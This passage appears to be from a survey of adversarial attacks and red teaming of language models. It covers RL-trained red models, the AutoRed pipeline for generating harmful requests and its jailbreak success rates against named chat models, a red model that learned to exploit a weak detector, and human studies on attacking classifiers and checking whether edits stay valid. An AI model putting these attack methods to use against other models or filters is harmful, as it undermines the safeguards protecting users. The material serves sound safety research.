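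A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested whether the attacks narrowed because the target learned to block most of them. Tava also trained a red model against a target that never changed. After 12 updates, the ratio was 0.50 with the fixed target and 0.89 with the one that was learning. Updating the target seems to have delayed the narrowing, though Tava ran each condition only once.

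The training method offers a better explanation. For each goal, the red model writes 16 attacks, and attack i gets a weight of

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 results. If four attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes texts like the four successes more likely and texts like the 12 failures less likely. Tava found that successful attacks were more alike than the full set from the very first update, so reinforcing them would be expected to reduce variety. Tava stops short of calling this the sole cause, because no experiment changed the reward itself.

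### Filtering with a learned verifier

Many automated attacks on chat assistants start from a list of harmful requests and rewrite them, which limits how far the results can differ from the list. In *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025), the attack model instead starts from a short description of an imaginary person and writes a request from that person's point of view, so different descriptions lead to different requests.

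Running every request on several target models takes a lot of compute, so AutoRed trains a separate model, the verifier, to predict the results. AutoRed first runs a small batch of requests on six small models and scores each request by how many of them produce a harmful reply. The verifier trains on these scores and learns to predict a score from 0 to 6 from the request alone. AutoRed then writes requests in bulk, keeps those with high predicted scores and sends the others back to the attack model for revision.

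Diao and colleagues made a "Hard" test set of 820 requests that scored 6 and a "Medium" test set of 6,342 requests that scored 5. They tried both sets on eight larger models from 2024. The table compares the sets' success rates on four of these models with those of ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites existing requests.

| Target model | AutoRed Hard | AutoRed Medium | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 77.7% | 74.9% |
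| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 29.2% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 Chat | 83.8% | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3% | 69.4% | 41.3% |

AutoRed's requests were also more varied. Its Hard set scored 0.83 on a measure of how much the requests in a set differ in meaning, while ReNeLLM scored 0.67. This is consistent with the earlier results, because AutoRed never trains its attack model on success. Its success comes from filtering, which discards some of the requests it generates.

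Like the private drafts in the earlier example, these discarded requests don't count toward the success rates. In one test, the attack model revised 50,000 requests that had scored 0. After one round, only 618 of the revisions (about 1.2%) scored 5 or 6.

It is also unclear how many of the requests were harmful. When Diao and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B whether the Hard requests might lead to unsafe output, it flagged only 16% of them. They conclude that the harmful intent is well hidden, but it is also possible that some requests were harmless and the program judging the replies was too strict.

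### A red model for goals it has not seen

A red model trained against one classifier learns to produce whatever that classifier detects. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended to train a red model that can pursue any goal described in plain language. A large model turns the description into specific cases, possible approaches and five yes-or-no questions for checking whether a reply meets the goal. A smaller red model writes an attack, the target replies, and an LLM judge answers the questions. In the best-performing version, the red model's reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack.

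On new cases of the 15 training goals, training raised the success rate from 34% to 85%. On unseen goals, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%. Another version of the red model reached 38% on the unseen goals, but it had scored lower on the validation cases used to choose the best version, so 29% is the fairer figure. Separate detection programs scored the unseen goals, so the gain is less likely to have come from exploiting the judge used in training. For some goals the rate was zero, because the large model had changed the details so much that the attacks aimed at something the detector did not check for.

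In an early experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, the red model learned to exploit a weak detector. The goal was to make the target write malicious software, but the detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The red model learned to ask vaguely for a script, and the detector counted ordinary code as a success. The researchers saw little of this after they switched to many goals and more detailed checks.

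Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained versions. Among the trained versions, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. The researchers then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one configuration, this increased both variety and success on unseen goals but slightly reduced success on the training goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the red model became almost useless.

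## Human attackers, and people working with programs

An attack on a language model involves four jobs: choosing a starting point, proposing a text, testing it on the target model and checking that it is valid. Programs can do the first three quickly, but they often can't check validity, because that requires knowing what the right response would be. People can usually judge this, but they are slow. Researchers have therefore divided the jobs between people and programs in several ways.

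*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao et al., 2017) describes a contest in which teams tried to fool sentiment classifiers they could not query. Later studies let people test each attempt immediately. Crowdworkers attacked a detector of offensive language in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau et al., 2019) and entailment models in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams et al., 2019). Trivia enthusiasts attacked question-answering systems in *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez et al., 2018). In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo et al., 2021), people and programs edited the same film reviews. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), a language model did some of the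 writing.

| Study | Starting point | Who proposes the text | How it reaches the target | Who certifies validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | A sentence from the organisers | People on two teams, programs on two | The classifiers' builders run it after the attackers have finished | The attackers |
| Dinan and colleagues | A blank page, sometimes with a topic | A crowdworker | Live, with two tries per point | The same crowdworker |
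| Nie and colleagues | A passage and a label from the researchers | A crowdworker | Live, with up to five or ten tries | Two or three other crowdworkers |
| Wallace and colleagues | An answer that the author picks | A quiz author, guided by highlighted words | Live, as the author types | Quiz players, for a sample of questions |
| Mozes and colleagues | A random film review | A crowdworker, guided by highlighted words | Live, after each edit | Other crowdworkers |
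| Ziegler and colleagues, by hand | A blank page | A contractor | Live | Hired labellers |
| Ziegler and colleagues, paraphrases | An earlier attack | GPT-3 | The researchers run it and discard failures | Hired labellers |
| Ziegler and colleagues, with a tool | An existing story passage | A contractor, with a program suggesting words | Live | Hired labellers |
| Lee and Kahng | A developer's instructions to a model | A language model | The program runs it | The developer |

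Researchers often say that these set-ups have a "model in the loop", but the only model involved is often the target, not one that helps with the attack. The crowdworkers in the studies by Dinan and colleagues and Nie and colleagues learned how the target responded but had no help with the writing.

### Attacking without a live target

The attackers in Ettinger and colleagues' contest, called breakers, saw only how the classifiers had labelled an earlier set of 500 sentences from film reviews, so they had to guess where the classifiers would go wrong. Each breaker made a pair by changing part of a sentence from another set. The organisers' example was changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", since a simple classifier might treat "mad" as a sign of a negative opinion. A change could keep the correct label or reverse it, as in a contrast set.

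A pair "broke" a classifier if the classifier got one sentence right and the other wrong. The organisers also asked for small, specific changes, so that they could trace the failure to an identifiable cause. Team j's score was an average over N classifiers:

score(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ accᵢ × breakᵢⱼ / |Dⱼ|

Here accᵢ is classifier i's accuracy on the earlier sentences, breakᵢⱼ is the number of team j's pairs that broke classifier i, and |Dⱼ| is the number of pairs team j submitted. Breaking an accurate classifier therefore counted for more than breaking an inaccurate one.

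Teams from Utrecht University and Ohio State University, which used ideas from linguistics, scored 31.2 and 28.7. Two teams that generated their pairs with programs and then checked or selected them by hand scored 19.3 and 7.5. The higher-scoring of these two, from the University of Melbourne, did as well as the two leading teams against only one classifier, which the Melbourne team had built. Four teams are too few to show that people are better attackers than programs, and attack programs have improved a lot since 2017.

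Each of the six classifiers failed on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. All six failed on one pair from Ohio State. The original sentence called a film "a little too willing" to indulge its own weirdness, and the team changed this to "just willing enough". The team labelled the new sentence positive, while every classifier still labelled it negative. But the new sentence also calls the film "sometimes repulsive", so some readers would label it negative too.

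The breakers labeled their own pairs, although they could compare their labels with those from crowdworkers. Ettinger and colleagues later found that some of the breakers' labels were questionable and that some of the changes were too large to identify the specific cause of a system's failure. They recommended that future contests have outsiders check any label that another team disputes.

### Feedback from the target

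Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers could test each message on a BERT-based detector that labelled messages safe or offensive. They had to write something the detector would label safe but that was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They could earn up to five points, with two tries to earn each one. After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers trained a new detector on them and began another round. From then on, a message had to get past both the original detector and the newest one.

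| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got past the detectors | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.60 |
| Score expected from independent tries | 4.67 | 2.63 | 1.66 |
| Successful attacks containing profanity | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Successful attacks containing "not" | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

The expected score uses the earlier formula for repeated tries, 5 × [1 − (1 − p)²], where p is the share of messages that got past the detectors. The actual scores were slightly lower, so a second try was apparently no more likely to succeed than a first. Workers may still have learned from a failed try, but those who needed a second try were probably weaker attackers on average, which could hide any improvement.

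The attacks differed from ordinary offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 messages from workers who were not trying to beat a detector, and 18.2% of those contained profanity. In hand-labelled samples of 100 messages, figurative language appeared in 19% of the first-round attacks and 11% of the ordinary messages. One attack included the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

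The task became easier again when the workers replied to part of a conversation. Their average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the detector trained on all three earlier rounds. When one speaker said they loved reading, a worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply is insulting only as an answer to that remark, and the detector had learned from single messages.

The worker who wrote a message also judged whether it was offensive. This check is weak because a harmless message gets past the detector as easily as a subtle insult and would earn the same point. The points had no cash value, which limited the temptation to submit harmless messages, and Dinan and colleagues found the collected messages clearly offensive.

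Nie and colleagues had other people certify the examples. A crowdworker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a sentence that fit the label but that the entailment model would label differently. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

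After each try, the writer saw the probability that the model gave to each label. The writer had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model disagreed with the writer, two other workers judged the example, and a third broke any tie. Nie and colleagues discarded the example if the writer and these workers still disagreed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
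|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences on which the model and the writer disagreed | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Sentences on which verifiers confirmed that the model was wrong | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Share of disagreements confirmed as errors | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

Across all three rounds, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent successes, so the writers' own labels would have made the attack look nearly twice as successful as it was. The overestimate was larger in the later rounds because the model improved faster than the writers did. Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, while unconfirmed disagreements fell only from 11.4% of sentences to 8.5%.

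A linguistics expert reviewed 500 confirmed examples from each round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

The first target was a version of BERT, and the later ones were groups of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger relative. In the later rounds, each try went to a randomly chosen member of the group, so that workers couldn't rely on one model's quirks. They still found weaknesses that the members shared. A model of the same kind labelled only about 20% of the resulting test examples correctly, while guessing would have scored 33%. In the first round, 38% of the confirmed examples the expert studied involved numbers, such as working out someone's age from dates. Such examples were less common by the third round, when 63% required outside facts or further reasoning.

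### Showing writers what the target relies on

Wallace and colleagues showed their attackers more than the target system's answer. The attackers wrote questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As an attacker typed, the interface displayed the system's five best guesses and the point at which it first answered correctly, and highlighted the words that had most influenced the system.

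For a neural network, the interface estimated the importance of word i from a gradient:

importance(i) = (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word, and f is the network's confidence in its answer. The result is a fast but rough estimate, like HotFlip's, of how far the confidence would fall without the word.

In one example, a question writer chose Johannes Brahms as the answer and began with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms some pieces of music. The system recognised Brahms almost at once. The writer saw that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and replaced the name with a description of him as the archivist of a Viennese musical institution. The system then guessed Chopin. A later clue mentioned "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which let the system identify Brahms again, so the writer translated the title into German.

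A program would struggle to make such changes. When Wallace and colleagues applied Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrasing program to Quizbowl questions, only 3% of the results were valid. The human question writers could also abandon a clue and write another, since the finished question didn't have to resemble the first draft.

115 people wrote 1,213 questions, two-thirds of them against a system based on text search and the rest against a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted the new questions earlier, with 42% of the question left instead of 28%. The other questions went through the same submission process, but nobody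 tested all of them in this way.

The questions were much harder for computers. Those written against the search system reduced the accuracy of another system, which no author had targeted, from 54.1% to 32.4%. The strongest Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on questions written against the search system. In the other direction, questions written against the neural network had little effect on the search system.

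In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded familiar clues and 25% required several steps of reasoning. Another 26% used clues that the systems had never seen, so some of the failures reflect missing knowledge rather than misunderstood language.

It is less clear how much the highlighting helped, because Wallace and colleagues did not compare the question authors with a group working without highlights. The edit logs include cases where it plainly did help. One author removed a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" from a question about conic sections and added a clue about volume, and the search system changed its answer to "sphere". Another kept editing the words highlighted for the neural network, failed to fool it and gave up. Several said that the interface was most useful for revealing which clues were stock clues.

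### Programs that suggest the words

Ziegler and colleagues, at the research organisation Redwood Research, did measure how much a tool helped. Their target was a classifier that filtered the output of a story-writing program. It read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and was supposed to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury. An attack succeeded if the sentence did introduce one but the classifier's injury score was below 5%. They attacked the classifier in three ways, retraining it along the way:

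1. Contractors wrote passages by hand and checked the classifier's score.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier or no longer described an injury, since both kinds scored low.
3. Contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that highlighted influential words. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed possible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

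The tool's suggestions came from a language model that fills in blanks, as in BAE, but a person decided whether the passage still described an injury.

A smaller experiment measured the average time contractors needed to find a successful attack.

| Target | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier trained on all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

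The tool cut the contractors' working time by about a third on the original classifier and by about two-fifths on the retrained one. They also said the work was much more frustrating without it.

Many of the collected passages were not valid attacks. Contractors were supposed to submit a handwritten passage only if they believed it described an injury, but labellers found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten passages used for training. They found one in 62% of the passages written with the tool and in 21% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases probably did worst because labellers found no injury in more than half of the passages GPT-3 started from, and because discarding every paraphrase that the classifier caught favoured those in which the injury had disappeared. ToxiGen's program had a similar problem when it searched for hateful statements that a classifier would miss.

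The attackers' skill also affected the kinds of examples they produced. The contractors tended to produce borderline cases, especially against the retrained classifiers, while the researchers used the same tool to write passages with more direct injuries. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this partly to the researchers' different strategies.

They also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but they had no program to certify the attacks. If a model could reliably recognise the injuries their classifier missed, they could have used that model as the classifier. Instead, they rewarded the attacking model for texts on which two classifiers gave very different answers. This often produced harmless texts that one classifier wrongly rejected, and the texts also became repetitive.

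In Lee and Kahng's system, a program generates test cases and a person judges the model's responses. The system is for developers who control a language model by writing instructions for it, such as the moderator of a small online community who may want to allow slang that a general-purpose filter would block. The system writes inputs that the instructions might not cover clearly and runs the model on them. The developer marks any wrong response and explains what is wrong with it. The system then generates similar cases for the developer to label, and keeps all the cases to test later versions of the instructions.

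In a study with 16 participants, this system led people to build larger test sets and write more specific instructions than a baseline system did. The developer has to confirm the failures because they are judged against the developer's own policy. That standard may not be settled in advance. Lee and Kahng discuss earlier research which found that people's criteria change as they look at a model's outputs.

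### The same people under different rules

Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a film-review classifier that was 93.8% accurate on ordinary reviews. Each worker did four tasks in the same order, with four texts per task.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a review with a given sentiment | The classifier gave the intended label 90% of the time |
| Write a review that the classifier will mislabel | 80% success |
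| Swap words in an existing review, without restrictions | 86% success |
| Swap words while preserving meaning and grammar | 49% success |

In the last two tasks, workers could replace words but not add or delete them. The interface highlighted influential words and showed the classifier's prediction after each edit. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds of edits before moving on to another review.

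The fall from 86% to 49% suggests that the constraints made the task much harder. But the 86% is not a rate of valid attacks, because a worker could succeed by replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful". The 80% for free writing is reliable only if the writers produced the sentiment they were asked for. The workers were also more experienced, and perhaps more tired, by the fourth task, because Mozes and colleagues used the first three mainly as practice. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers on the fourth task, possibly because they applied the constraints more strictly.

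Four programs then attacked the 170 reviews that the workers had edited in the fourth task. One, SememePSO, combines particle swarm optimisation with a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. Other crowdworkers rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Success with sentiment kept | Average queries | Reviews with added grammar errors |
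|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it, and is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. People fooled the classifier more often than the genetic attack or BAE, but less often than either when only attacks that kept the sentiment the same are counted. This may be because the workers could use any word they liked, including ones that changed a review's sentiment, while most of the programs had built-in limits on similarity.

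Raters judged whole reviews, so a program's edit could reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing the review's sentiment score. One reviewer complained about "one of the dullest movies" they had seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", while TextFooler changed it to "neatest", which reverses the complaint. Raters still gave TextFooler's version the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of the review was so hostile. Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between those made by people and those made by any of the programs.

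Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but the human count excludes the queries used to highlight words, while TextFooler's count includes the queries it uses to rank words. Highlighting required testing the classifier with each word masked, which would add about 200 queries for a 200-word review and bring the human total close to BAE's.

Human attacks also take a lot of time. The workers took 111 minutes on average to edit four reviews, or about 28 minutes each. They could not realistically have made thousands of tries, so nobody knows how their success rate would have changed with more attempts. Mozes and colleagues suggest also testing the programs with as few queries as people used. With 11 queries, TextFooler could not finish ranking the words in a typical review.

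A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), examined how people chose their words, using only edits that had kept the sentiment. The clearest difference from the automated attacks was that people used more common replacements. All the attackers tended to choose words that were rarer in the classifier's training data than the originals, such as "galling" for "annoying". But a person's replacement was typically about 1.8 times rarer than the original, compared with about 4.5 times for the genetic attack and 12 times for TextFooler. A defence that looks for unexpectedly rare words would probably catch fewer human edits.

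People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except the genetic attack. Words that express sentiment made up 22.9% of the words people replaced, compared with 16.5% to 21.8% for the programs. People preferred to edit the beginning and end of a review, although edits there didn't affect the classifier more than edits in the middle. The first few rounds of edits had the largest effect, and changes after about the sixth round usually did little.

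The workers did not simply follow the highlighting, since a word's importance had almost no correlation with how early they replaced it (−0.05). Attacks that replaced more important words succeeded somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). These results come from one small group attacking one film-review classifier, and Mozes and colleagues had no information about the workers' language skills.

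### People and automated red teaming

The same problems affect comparisons of human and automated red teaming of chat assistants. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) favors automation because programs can try far more inputs and because it reduces people's exposure to harmful material. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges, but people sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning.

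Such results depend on which people take part and what the researchers count. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average participant may perform much worse than a skilled attacker. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean they find fewer failures or take longer. The choice of measure also matters in Mozes and colleagues' results, where people look efficient per query but TextFooler succeeded on far more reviews.

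The comparisons also mostly concern who writes the text. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists 17 manual red-teaming projects in which people wrote the inputs and four in which they evaluated the results. An attack can therefore be automated in one part and still depend on people in another. A program that writes thousands of inputs also produces thousands of results that someone has to check. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because the field has no standard definition of success.

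## Checking that an edited text is still valid

An edited text is evidence against a model only if the model's new answer is wrong. Attack programs can rarely determine the right answer for a text they have just changed, so they check something easier, such as whether the new words are synonyms of the old ones or whether the new sentence resembles the original. To find out how well these checks work, several groups of researchers have asked people to read and judge the edited texts.

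### Five criteria

An edit may have to leave the correct answer unchanged, keep the same meaning, be grammatical, stay close to the original wording, or show no sign of tampering. It can meet any one of these requirements and fail another. Morris and colleagues' definition includes all of them except leaving the correct answer unchanged. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) makes that a separate requirement, alongside fooling the model, resembling the original and reading fluently.

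| Criterion met | Edit | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "why" becomes "wherefore", when the task is to date the English | Same correct answer |
| Same correct answer | "The plot is dull" becomes "The acting is dull", when the task is to label sentiment | Same meaning |
| Closeness in wording | "The film is good" becomes "The film is not good" | Same meaning, and same correct answer |
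| Good grammar | "surprisingly romantic ride" becomes "surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Same meaning |
| No sign of tampering | "My wife and I loved it" becomes "Me and my wife loved it" | Good grammar, by formal standards |

TextFooler actually made the "motorbike" edit to a film review. A paraphrase that changes every word would need a sixth row, since it keeps the meaning but exceeds any limit on how much the wording may change.

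An edited picture that is similar enough to the original usually keeps the same correct label. Text needs a separate check on the label because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a program without one could "attack" a sentiment classifier just by replacing "amazing" with "awful". They measure similarity and fluency partly with software, but have human judges check the label.

Only the first criterion determines whether a classifier has made a mistake, so a study that tests one of the others can lead to a very different conclusion about the same attack.

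### Testing meaning and grammar

Morris and colleagues tested whether the synonyms chosen by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserve meaning. They sampled 100 successfully edited reviews for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten judgements of each from paid crowdworkers. The workers saw the original and edited versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

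Morris and colleagues proposed that an edit's ratings should average at least 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, where 3 means "not sure". The wording of the question matters because earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. The workers also differed in their ratings, with only about five of the ten choosing the most popular option for a typical edit.

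LanguageTool, a free grammar checker based mainly on hand-written rules, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" appeared before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the edited ones.

To test whether people can detect edits, one study showed workers a shuffled mix of original sentences and sentences edited by the TextFooler attack, and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 81% of the originals unaltered, but also 43% of the edited sentences.

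Morris and colleagues then built the stricter version of TextFooler whose constraints they also used in their comparison of searches. It represents words and sentences as lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The original TextFooler accepts a replacement word whose similarity to the original word is as low as 0.5. Morris and colleagues raised this minimum to 0.9 after asking workers whether particular swaps preserved the meaning. For whole sentences, they had workers rate edits made with five different minimums and chose 0.98. The stricter version also rejects any edit that adds an error detected by LanguageTool.

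| Texts | Meaning rating, original version | Meaning rating, stricter version | Success rate, original version | Success rate, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Bowman and colleagues' entailment pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
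| MultiNLI, another set of entailment pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Workers also found the stricter edits harder to spot, and they correctly guessed whether a text had been altered only 58.8% of the time. One of these edits changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". A BERT classifier labelled the original review negative but wrongly labelled the edited one positive.

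The limit on word similarity caused most of the fall in success. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the others, success rates rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised them to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar check raised them by less than two percentage points.

They conclude that models resist synonym attacks fairly well when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a threshold strict enough to make edits good on average also rejects some good ones. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. The stricter version of TextFooler found no acceptable edit for that review, although "presentable" is barely more positive than "passable". The rates of 5% to 15% are therefore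 cautious estimates of how often synonym swaps can expose a real mistake.

### Why the label survives more often than the meaning

In the comparison of human and automated attacks described earlier, Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of TextFooler's successful edits kept the sentiment of the review. This is consistent with the rating of 3.28, because their raters judged whether each review was positive or negative, not whether its meaning had changed. They judged the sentiment to be the same even when TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest".

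Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both properties in one study. They used nine attacks that swap words to edit film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each of their 378 participants answered a questionnaire in three parts:

1. The participant read five original and five edited texts, one at a time. For each, they labelled the sentiment, rated the clarity and grammar, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.
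2. They read four more edited texts, were told how many words had changed, and tried to pick them out.
3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and rated how well each edit preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

The table shows six of the nine attacks. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, and PSO uses particle swarm optimisation.

| Texts | Participants gave the correct label | Meaning preserved, out of 4 | Judged computer-altered |
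|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | Not applicable | 21.4% |

People labelled TextFooler's edits almost as accurately as the originals, but rated their meaning between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. The gap was even wider for the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, which also swaps words greedily. Attacks that preserved the meaning better also tended to preserve the label, but a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

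Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants gave 28% of the edited texts a different label from the original's. Participants also mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts, so the edits account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For the BAE attack, the edits account for about 33 points, and participants' labels for its edited reviews matched the original labels only slightly more often than chance.

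BAE did much better in Mozes and colleagues' study, where 82% of its successful edits kept the sentiment. Review length is a likely reason, because one changed word matters more in a review of 50 words than in one of 200. Xu and colleagues also used reviews of at most 50 words and found many changed labels. They set three attacks to lower a classifier's accuracy from about 97% to roughly 70%, then asked crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of 50 edits from each. The workers found the original sentiment in 69% of TextFooler's edits, 57% of HotFlip's word swaps and 33% of the third attack's edits, compared with 86% of unedited reviews.

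Part of the difference between 69% and 93% comes from how the question was asked. Xu and colleagues let workers answer "cannot tell", and workers chose this for 10% of TextFooler's edits, while Mozes and colleagues left out reviews whose average rating was exactly neutral. Without the "cannot tell" answers, TextFooler's figure would rise from 69% to about 77%. TextFooler's remaining edits had reversed the sentiment. Xu and colleagues say that such attacks "cheat", because they reveal no weakness in the classifier.

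Their results for HotFlip also show that similar wording does not guarantee a good paraphrase. Its edits scored 80 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, but workers called 81% of them bad paraphrases.

### What readers notice

When participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought a computer had altered a text, they picked out 45% of the changed words, or 52% if they knew how many to look for. They were more suspicious of unclear texts, and thought a computer had altered 87% of the edited texts whose meaning they called "not clear", compared with 26% of those they called "very clear".

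Texts with more changed words were less clear and more suspicious, but participants labelled them just as accurately. Limiting the number of changed words may therefore make an attack harder to notice without making it more valid.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found puzzling results on grammar and concluded that it does not explain why texts seem unnatural. Participants suspected tampering in 44.6% of the edited texts in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. They also reported fewer errors as the number of changed words rose, although LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more. They reported the most errors for one attack, but the fewest for that same attack when they compared its edits with the originals.

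A simpler explanation may be that the analysis reversed the answers to the grammar question. Participants were asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If "yes" was counted as a report of errors, correcting this would remove all three oddities, and grammatical mistakes would make readers more suspicious, as one would expect. The study's other finding about grammar does not depend on that question. Participants who saw both versions reported added errors in 40.6% of the edited texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

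### Edits that fool the similarity checker

Many attacks accept an edit only if a second model scores its similarity to the original at or above a set minimum. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* points out that this second model can be wrong too. If it gives a high score to an edit that changes the meaning, the attack records a failure by the target model, even though the second model made the mistake. The paper calls such an edit a second-order adversarial example.

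In one entailment pair, the first sentence described two bearded men sitting side by side. The second sentence, "Two men are sitting down", became "Two women are standing down". The target model correctly changed its label from entailment to contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to compare sentences, gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93. TextFooler's minimum is 0.5, so an attack with that limit would have counted the edit as a success.

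To measure how easily checkers accept edits that change a text's meaning, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* uses an attack that replaces words with antonyms instead of synonyms. The attack succeeds if it replaces at least three words while the similarity stays above a threshold ε. A language model filters out antonyms that are unlikely in their context. The test compares the attack's success rate with that of an ordinary synonym attack under the same checker, for many values of ε, and combines the results in a score. A score near 1 means that the checker lets through many synonym attacks before it lets through many antonym attacks. A checker that cannot distinguish the two kinds of attack scores 0.

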